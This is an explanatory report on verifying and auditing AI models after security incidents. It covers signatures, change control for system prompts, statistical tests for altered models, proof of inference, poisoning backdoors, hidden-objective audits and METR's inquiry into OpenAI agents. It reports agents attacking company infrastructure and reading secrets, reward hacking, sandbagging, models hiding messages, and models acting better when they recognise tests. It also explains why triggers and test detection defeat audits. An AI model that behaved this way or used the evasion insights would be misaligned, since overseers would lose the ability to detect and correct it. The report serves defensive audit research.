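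The eight-country guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) says was updated in March 2026, recommends using hashes and signatures for models and keeping a registry of the specific versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved. NSA's *AI Data Security*, whose co-authors include the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, extends the idea to training data. The ten practices listed in ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) include using signatures on trusted revisions of data.

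The US standards institute, NIST, is further behind. Its draft outline (NIST, 2026) proposes controls that closely match this problem: a baseline configuration, change control, limits on who can make changes, integrity checks and an automated response when a check fails. But the outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Volumes on chatbots and agents are to follow, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

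NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. In late October, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had the January outline for download. The latest update on the page announced that NIST had renamed the project because an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

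Some publishers already sign their models. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 carries an OpenSSF signature. NVIDIA signs each version separately. IBM also signs models but calls the feature experimental. Sigstore still classed its signing tool as alpha software in October 2025.

Checking models' signatures is less well established than signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* finds that enforcement on the machines that download and run models "remains manual". A Sigstore tool distributed by Red Hat can verify a model automatically before a server starts using it, but only on servers that the operator has marked for checking. This is a serious gap, because an altered model with a broken signature still runs normally if nobody checks the signature.

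A model's size is one obstacle to detecting changes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that the largest models exceed a terabyte and argues that hashing them on ordinary processors is too slow to repeat at every stage. It proposes hashing them on graphics processors, which already run the models.

Converting a model also makes unauthorised changes harder to detect. Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to cut running costs. This changes nearly every byte, so the original hashes no longer apply and whoever made the conversion has to sign the model again. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is named after this problem. Sharif cites research in which attackers succeeded 88.7% of the time in planting altered weights in quantised models while passing standard security checks.

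Published signatures help only people who download a model. Customers who use Claude or ChatGPT over the internet have no model files to hash, so they depend on the company's internal checks.

### Change control for instructions

A system prompt is text, so a hash works on it too. The difficulty is deciding which version counts as approved. Software companies handle this with change control, which NIST's outline would apply to AI systems. Change control has four main parts.

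Version history records the exact wording of every version, who changed it and when. Requiring a second reviewer prevents the author of a change from approving it. Separation of duties also prevents anyone who can edit the prompt from putting it into service or rewriting the history. Ideally, an automated system installs approved versions and no staff can edit the live prompt directly.

The fourth part is an alert on any edit made outside this route. Every minute or so, a monitoring program can compare the hash of the live prompt with that of the latest approved version and page someone if they differ. The program does not have to judge whether the new wording is harmful, so it is simpler than systems that read agents' transcripts for signs of misconduct. False alarms should be rare if emergency fixes also go through a recorded route. The same comparison works for settings, such as which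 tools an agent may use.

### Grok's prompt in May 2025

xAI's account of Grok's "white genocide" answers describes a failure of these controls. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement about the edit, which somebody made in the early hours of Wednesday, May 14, without going through the usual review. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI said that it broke the company's internal policies.

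The public discovered the change to Grok through its irrelevant answers about white genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast's account received one when it asked about a player's statistics. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes another case, in which Grok answered a question about a pitcher's salary with an explanation of white genocide and an anti-apartheid song.

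The answers stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. Somebody at xAI had presumably noticed the problem by the time they stopped. But the company ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and announced no finding of its own until it published a statement late on Thursday, long after the public had seen the problem. In the statement, xAI did not say when it discovered the problem or whether the first warning came from its own systems or from users.

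The statement also omits most of what an auditor would need. VentureBeat notes that xAI named no one and gave no technical detail about exactly what changed or how the change got past the approval process. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that the company did not explain how the edit at first went unnoticed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not mention what happened to the staff involved.

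Grok generated replies to users that blamed "some rogue employee". These replies are worthless as evidence because a chatbot has no access to its operator's change records unless someone supplies them, and the replies may have paraphrased xAI's statement.

It was also the second such incident in about three months. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt change in February too. heise attributes the February change to a former OpenAI employee. So the company knew before May that one person could change Grok's instructions without approval, but someone was still able to do so in May.

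xAI promised three measures. The first was to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It did at least start: The Decoder reported that the prompts were online, and heise found that they consisted mainly of technical instructions. Publication helps outsiders to spot a bad instruction that the company has approved. It does not prove that the published text is the text Grok is running, and an employee who sneaks an edit into the live prompt is unlikely to update the public copy.

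The second promise was additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and the third was a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed. The statement gave outsiders no way to verify either promise. The team would shorten an episode, but it would respond only after users had received the bad answers.

Grok's "MechaHitler" posts in July do not show that xAI broke its second promise, because NPR linked them to a directive in the prompt, not to an edit that had bypassed review. If xAI had approved the directive, comparing the live prompt with the approved version would have shown no difference. The same comparison would have caught the May edit, made at 3:15 a.m., within minutes and without anyone reading Grok's answers.

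In May, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the unauthorised edit had caused this. Investigators with a full version history of the prompt could test this by asking the bot the same question many times under each version and comparing the answers.

### When every hash is valid

A hash shows only that a file matches a record, so the check is reliable only if the record is. The eight-country guidance warns that verification detects changes made after publication, but not earlier ones. Google (2025), which helped to develop the OpenSSF tools, says its guarantee similarly depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy.

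This condition is hard to meet after an intrusion. At OpenAI, an investigator would want a known-good baseline made before the agents first wrote to the package server and stored where they could not reach it. Any signing key among the secrets the agents read in July would be suspect. The guidance also suggests rebuilding a model from its published components and comparing the result with the original. For a large model this means repeating the training, which is extremely expensive and rarely reproduces the weights exactly.

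Insiders with signing rights are a harder problem. Requiring two people to approve a release makes it harder for one dishonest employee to sign a bad model, but not for two who cooperate. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the attackers got malicious code into the company's build process, and SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a routine update. This is more troubling than a leaked signing key, which is the problem CoSAI uses the attack to illustrate. A second approver would not have helped if both people were looking at the uncorrupted source code.

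Approved training can also introduce a fault. Training that OpenAI chose to run made its July models more inclined to probe for security flaws, so every checkpoint could have carried a valid signature. A model trained on undetected poisoned data could also carry one. CoSAI accepts that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

It does suggest signing more than the files. A developer could also sign a statement of the data, process and parent model that produced each checkpoint, along with its test scores. If investigators found a faulty checkpoint, they could use these statements to list every model descended from it. OpenAI overlooked one little-used checkpoint when it first shut down the July models, and signed statements might have helped it include that checkpoint from the start.

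## Can tampering be detected from a model's behaviour?

An auditor can often tell from a model's answers that somebody has replaced or retrained the model, as long as there is a trusted version to compare it with. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to find, and some faults would go undetected however many tests an auditor could practically run.

Testing a model's behaviour matters to customers, who have no files to check, and to auditors who have checked the files and found nothing wrong.

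### Comparing two sets of answers

A model usually answers the same question differently each time, because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The auditor has to test whether the suspect model gives each possible answer as often as the original does, which statisticians call a two-sample test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one for people who reach a model over the internet and cannot see its weights. It works as follows:

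1. The auditor picks some prompts and collects several answers to each from the suspect model and from a reference. The reference can be a published copy of the weights, or answers saved from the same service at an earlier date.
2. A program compares every pair of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. It averages these counts within the reference answers, within the suspect's answers and between the two groups. The score is the sum of the two within-group averages, minus twice the between-group average.
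4. The program shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the score and repeats this many times. If the real score beats 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

Suppose the reference model completes a sentence with "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", and the suspect model completes it with "a dog ran off" and "a dog sat down". The reference answers match at three positions and the suspect's at two. The four pairs that take one answer from each model match at zero, two, zero and one positions, an average of 0.75. The score adds the two within-model counts and subtracts twice this average, giving 3 + 2 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the models were identical, answers would match about as often between models as within them, and the score would be close to zero. But four answers are too few to draw a conclusion, because they can be divided into two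 pairs in only three ways, so the highest score would occur a third of the time by chance.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. The alterations were quantisation and watermarking, which adds a statistical pattern to a model's text so that people can recognise its source. The test was much weaker when the only change was from full precision to 16-bit numbers. It would almost certainly miss an edit to a single weight among billions.

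Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples and detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data. This worked even when the new examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Retraining a model to change one behaviour will probably also change its other answers slightly, and an auditor can detect this without knowing which behaviour was targeted.

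The test also did well on real services. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its version of the smallest model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's versions passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

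A failed test doesn't show that anyone tampered with a model. Companies quantise models to save money, and only two of the nine had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. At the usual 5% threshold, a company that tested an unchanged model every day would also get about 18 false alarms a year, so it would want a stricter threshold or a second test before it alerted anyone.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the method to three unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, alongside a technique that identifies a model from its style of answering. On mathematics and science questions, one service's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. The paper warns that passing the test does not prove a service provides the model it advertises, because the result covers only the answers sampled.

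Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues propose a closer check called Token-DiFR, which compares the tokens a service produced with the predictions of a trusted copy of the model. Two correct runs can differ slightly because of rounding in the arithmetic, and the method is designed to distinguish these harmless differences from errors and tampering.

All these methods need something trustworthy to compare the model against. An auditor who arrives after a breach and has neither the original weights nor saved answers cannot use them. A developer could avoid this problem with little effort by saving a few thousand answers from each version at release and storing them where neither staff nor agents can rewrite them.

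### Proving which model answered

Statistical tests assess batches of answers and give probabilities, whereas cryptography can in principle establish whether a particular model produced a particular answer. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that does this for one large model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare.

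The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights that does not reveal them. After the model answers a prompt, software generates a proof that those weights produce that answer from that prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor. If the text came from another model, the check fails (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026).

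This would complement hashes, which show what was on the disk when the model loaded but not what the server did afterwards. It would also help outside evaluators. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that evaluation results may not be valid for a modified model, so an auditor needs to know whether the version in use is the one evaluators tested.

Systems of this type have become much faster. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best of them as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one high-end graphics processor, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second. At that rate, it would need about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens,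 which by Anthropic's account took an earlier system called VerInf 14.3 hours with the same model.

The method still takes a lot of computation. Help Net Security puts the overhead at about 72 times the ordinary graphics-processor time, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes much less. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to verify. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

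An auditor could reduce the processing time by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has answered, so the auditor could choose the sample once the answers had been sent and the provider could no longer change them. Based on the figure of 72, proving one request in 1,000 would add about 7% to the processing time. Exame also points out that, because the proof comes afterwards, a falsified answer can reach the user before anyone detects it.

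The prototype is far from working on a commercial chatbot. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far less than many real conversations, and only models of Maverick's general design. It also proves answers from a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas ordinary services use decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary decimal arithmetic with the whole-number version's choices, and none matched at every position, even though nobody had substituted another model. FlashProve can tolerate such differences under looser rules, but passing them does not establish how the text was generated.

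Customers also have to get the commitment from a trusted party other than the service they are checking. Otherwise, a dishonest service could commit to a cheap model, call it by an expensive model's name and give a valid proof for every answer. A proof may also cover only some of the tokens in a reply, leaving the rest unverified.

The proof software could have faults of its own. Anthropic used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove properties of the protocol and of a slow verifier. It has no such proof for the fast verifier intended for daily use, though the fast verifier agreed with the slow one on every test. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The company describes the project as an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plans to add it to Claude.

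FlashProve would have been little help with Grok's "white genocide" answers. The reported fault was in the system prompt, so the weights could have been the right ones. Checking a proof requires the full prompt, and users could not see the edited instructions. Like a signature, a proof would also be valid for a model that was already faulty when the provider made the commitment. To find that kind of fault, the auditor has to test the model for bad behaviour.

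### How many tests does a rare fault need?

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of prompts. A random prompt triggers no misbehaviour with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent random prompts all trigger none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a fault occurs once in 10,000 prompts, an auditor who runs 1,000 tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and one who runs 10,000 has only a 63% chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the frequency of the fault, which is about 30,000 in this case.

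| Frequency of the fault | Tests for a 95% chance of one sighting | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean result. If 30,000 tests reveal no fault, the fault probably occurs less than once in 10,000 prompts. A service that gives 10 million answers a day could still produce hundreds of faults daily.

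An auditor can afford to ask a model 30,000 short questions, but may not be able to afford 30,000 long agent runs. If an auditor had run each of the 898 exercises in OpenAI's July evaluation once and found no misconduct, the result would have ruled out only misconduct that occurs in more than about one run in 300. OpenAI's production harness and system prompt cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so an auditor testing with those safeguards in place would need more than a hundred times as many runs to see the behaviour that remained.

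These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if somebody recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the people or programs reading the answers miss half the cases, the auditor needs twice as many tests. The tests must also be independent. An auditor who rewords the same question 30,000 times learns very little about how the model responds to other questions.

Choosing better tests helps more than running more of them. Concentrating on the hard tasks and long runs in which OpenAI's agents behaved worst would raise *p*, so an auditor would need fewer runs, but the result would no longer be the rate in everyday use.

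### Triggers and poisoned training data

Random testing cannot detect a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, if ordinary prompts never contain that trigger. In that case, *p* is zero for ordinary prompts, and the formula gives zero however large *n* is. Guessing the trigger is also unlikely to work. If it is a sequence of ten letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so an auditor who tried a billion of them would have about one chance in 141,000 of finding it.

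An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's servers, because developers train models largely on text from the internet, where anybody can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much malicious text an attacker would need to get into the training data. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

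Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on datasets of between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives the 250 documents' share of the training data as 0.00016%. An auditor who read documents at random would be unlikely to find them.

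Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and the behaviour they set off as low-stakes. More complicated or harmful behaviour might take more documents. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the 400-billion-weight Maverick. But the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant while the datasets grew about fortyfold, so developers have no good reason to rely on size for protection. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

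An auditor has a better chance of detecting a backdoor if it was introduced during fine-tuning, since there should be an earlier checkpoint to compare against. The evidence from Gao and colleagues suggests that a two-sample test on responses to ordinary prompts might reveal the retraining, even if nobody has found the trigger. The test would not show what the retraining was for, and the developer may have fine-tuned the model for good reasons at the same time. If the malicious documents were in the original training data, every checkpoint saved after the model trained on them could carry the backdoor, and there may be no clean version to use as a reference.

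### Searching for a hidden objective

Many hidden behaviours appear under conditions that an investigator could guess. For example, a model might favour one company's staff or give slanted advice on one political subject. Researchers study how well auditors find such behaviours by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it.

The best-known exercise of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues published in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from its training process instead of doing what its developers wanted (reward hacking), and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model then searched for the objective, and three found it.

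This result was encouraging, but it came from only one model and four teams. The exercise was also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot take part again. In July 2025, Bricken and colleagues addressed this by having AI agents investigate the same model instead of human teams, since an agent can start afresh as many times as needed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 56 models. They took 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests, and planted each in four versions of a Llama model. Half the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all 56 not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

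The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus an adjustment to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
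| Conversation, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many continuations of raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three most successful methods used a helper model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write those prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. The investigator left the text-continuation tool unused in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

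These methods found some behaviours that conversation alone nearly always missed. One set of models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everybody else normally. The investigator rarely claimed to work there, so its questions were unlikely to reveal the behaviour. But when it made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they were from Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

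Tools for reading or changing a model's internal activity gave limited help. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the stronger training against confession. The honesty adjustment often led models to admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

Still, auditors sometimes need access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Taylor and colleagues on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. Auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the sandbaggers. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training much better than they could by asking questions. This comparison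 looks promising after a breach, but it again requires a clean checkpoint.

The most worrying result in AuditBench is for models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who starts out giving such a model a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour should lower that estimate only to about 44% if the investigator finds nothing, even assuming that the investigator never accuses a clean model.

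AuditBench's test conditions were easier than those of a real audit. All 56 models had something to find, and the investigator had ten guesses. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and making ten accusations against a sound model would waste a lot of time. AuditBench is therefore much better for comparing tools than for estimating how often a real audit would succeed.

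It could also make auditing look easier or harder than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely in training, as OpenAI's apparently did. But they also expect more capable investigators to make better use of the tools, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available in 2026.

### Models that recognise a test

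Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it detects tests and behaves better in them, the auditor will see faults less often than users do. Suppose a model misbehaves on one in 10,000 prompts in use, but detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The rate in testing falls to one in 100,000, so the auditor needs about 300,000 tests instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If the model detects every test, no number of tests is enough. The auditor usually does not know how many tests the model has detected, and so cannot reliably correct the result.

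In a small artificial example from AuditBench, one set of models hid messages about AI welfare in their output, but only when they believed they were producing training data for other models. A trigger that depends on a model's beliefs about its situation is harder to reproduce than a particular word or phrase, because the auditor has to make the situation convincing.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation can also affect its behaviour outside a planted experiment, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 decided that the real internet was fake. Such a model may take risks that it would otherwise avoid, so an audit could overstate a fault as well as miss one.

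Auditors can search a model's chain of thought for remarks about being in a test and report those runs separately. But a model can act on a suspicion that it never writes down, so the remaining runs may also be affected.

Researchers have also tried changing a model's internal activity so that it acts as if it were in ordinary use, as Hua and colleagues did in 2025 with a model they had trained to recognise evaluations. The false confessions in AuditBench are a reason for caution, because an adjustment meant to reveal a model's normal behaviour can itself cause behaviour that the model would not normally show.

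Auditors can avoid the problem of models recognising tests by examining records of real work. If an attacker has used a trigger, the records may contain it. There can also be far more records than tests, which makes rare faults easier to find. A fault that occurred once in 10 million transcripts would appear about 48 times in a collection of 481 million, the number Anthropic searched. The auditor would still need a search that recognises the fault and covers every run, which Anthropic's first search did not. The records also contain customers' private information, so a developer may be reluctant to let outsiders read them.

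## Who carries out the audit, and on whose terms?

After the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, each company decided which outsiders could read its transcripts. The terms of the companies' invitations limited what those outsiders could ask and publish.

### Four kinds of auditor

| Who examines | Access | Who pays | Power to demand evidence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | Potentially everything | The company | Whatever management grants | Management decides |
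| A hired security firm | What the contract covers | The company | None beyond the contract | The client usually decides |
| A non-profit evaluator | What the company offers | Donors, often with free computing from the company | None | Negotiated each time |
| A public authority | What the law or an agreement allows | Taxpayers | Varies, but some can issue subpoenas | Wide, within secrecy laws |

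A company's own staff can search far more material than outside auditors can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's widened search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found no more cases as serious as the four already known. No outside team could have done this in a few days on site. But outsiders have to trust that the widened search worked, even though Anthropic's first search had failed.

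Security firms such as Mandiant have experience investigating many intrusions. The client usually controls the report, and companies often hire these firms through their lawyers to keep the findings confidential in case of a lawsuit. The public may therefore learn little more than that an investigation took place.

METR is the best-known non-profit evaluator of advanced models. KSL reports that it is funded by donations and takes no pay for its evaluations. However, AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also needs the companies' cooperation to study unreleased models.

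Public authorities differ widely in their powers. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so it is closer to METR than to a prosecutor. California's attorney general can use the courts to demand documents from OpenAI, but a lawsuit is slow and gives the company a strong reason to say as little as possible.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" can mean two weeks of questioning a chatbot or years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusion.

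| Level | Typical access | Duration | What auditors assume about deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, its chains of thought, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to models' internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Months at least | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them |
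| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | The company may be using large resources to cheat |

After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release rules. Neither would be likely to catch a company that hid an entire training run. An AAL-3 auditor should catch a large hidden run by accounting for the company's use of its computers. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the parties distrust each other from the start, such as a treaty between the United States and China.

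The higher levels also cover more of the company, which makes "abstraction errors" less likely. Brundage and colleagues use this term for cases where an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company's overall risk.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026 and hoped AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year, if companies and governments invested in the technology soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

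These sums are small for companies of this size. The conditions on independence are harder to meet. At AAL-2, an auditor should disclose the terms of the engagement, have other sources of income and wait a set period before taking a job with the company. At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body must receive the full, unredacted report.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

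OpenAI reached an agreement with METR on July 29, nine days after its responders linked its agents to the attack. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the agreement in unusual detail.

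The original plan allowed the investigators two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and again on August 15, bringing the total to six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received an overlapping set of 1,196, which OpenAI had selected with a simpler search for agents that used the main message board.

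OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. It said it started at June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the package server, that day. The investigators' remit did not include checking that explanation, nor did it cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May or the break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

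The agreement contained seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the hacking evaluation contribute to their behaviour?

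The first six resemble questions from a plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other questions from METR's plan: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and could correct it. The investigators could therefore blame the design of the test but could not look into the training.

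They were also not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of its internal investigation or its planned remedies. Bad findings on these subjects could harm a company most, and the public has only OpenAI's own account of them for this period.

The investigators interviewed nine researchers in some depth but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask OpenAI for data, and it provided more on several occasions. They also could not question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either.

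OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The private version of METR's report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

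METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, an amount within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

The model that read the transcripts was an awkward choice because it also accounted for about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that the model's account was deliberately misleading. Using a rival company's model would have reduced this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to trust a competitor with its transcripts.

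### Which level did it reach?

The investigation fits AAL-1 best, although Brundage and colleagues designed their scale for audits of companies, not inquiries into single events. It took about four weeks from agreement to publication, covered one episode, and did not examine the company's governance. It fell below AAL-1 in one respect, because it lacked the access to query the model that auditors have at that level.

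The evidence was better than the level suggests, because raw transcripts and staff interviews are closer to AAL-2. The investigators also checked OpenAI's assurance that they had a representative set of transcripts, which suggests they were not only trying to please the client. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board.

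The check could not detect everything, because it started from messages that OpenAI had copied from the server on July 20, after agents had gained wide access to the system. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but cannot rule it out. METR's account therefore deserves considerable trust on how agents cooperated that week, but it gives almost no assurance about how well OpenAI manages its models.

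### Was it independent?

Critics of the arrangement thought the team was far too small and the questions far too narrow. Some also argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company being investigated can redact the report. In their view, OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an outside review without submitting to one. They also pointed out that the company could end the cooperation at any time, or decline to invite anyone after the next incident.

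A footnote in METR's report, published before these objections, partly answers them. METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and it worried that a harsh experience might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It admits that this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

The admission is honest, but it supports the critics. If an evaluator softens its wording to keep access, readers can't tell by how much. But declining the invitation would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The concern about access also did not stop METR from publishing damaging facts, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

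METR has also contradicted a company that gave it non-public material. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, which shows that an invited, unpaid evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding and still be invited back, though one case is weak evidence about how companies treat critics in general.

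A company can influence an audit without censoring the evaluator, by choosing one whose methods are unlikely to find its particular weakness. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites experts who are concerned that OpenAI and Anthropic pick their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

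### What changed at Anthropic

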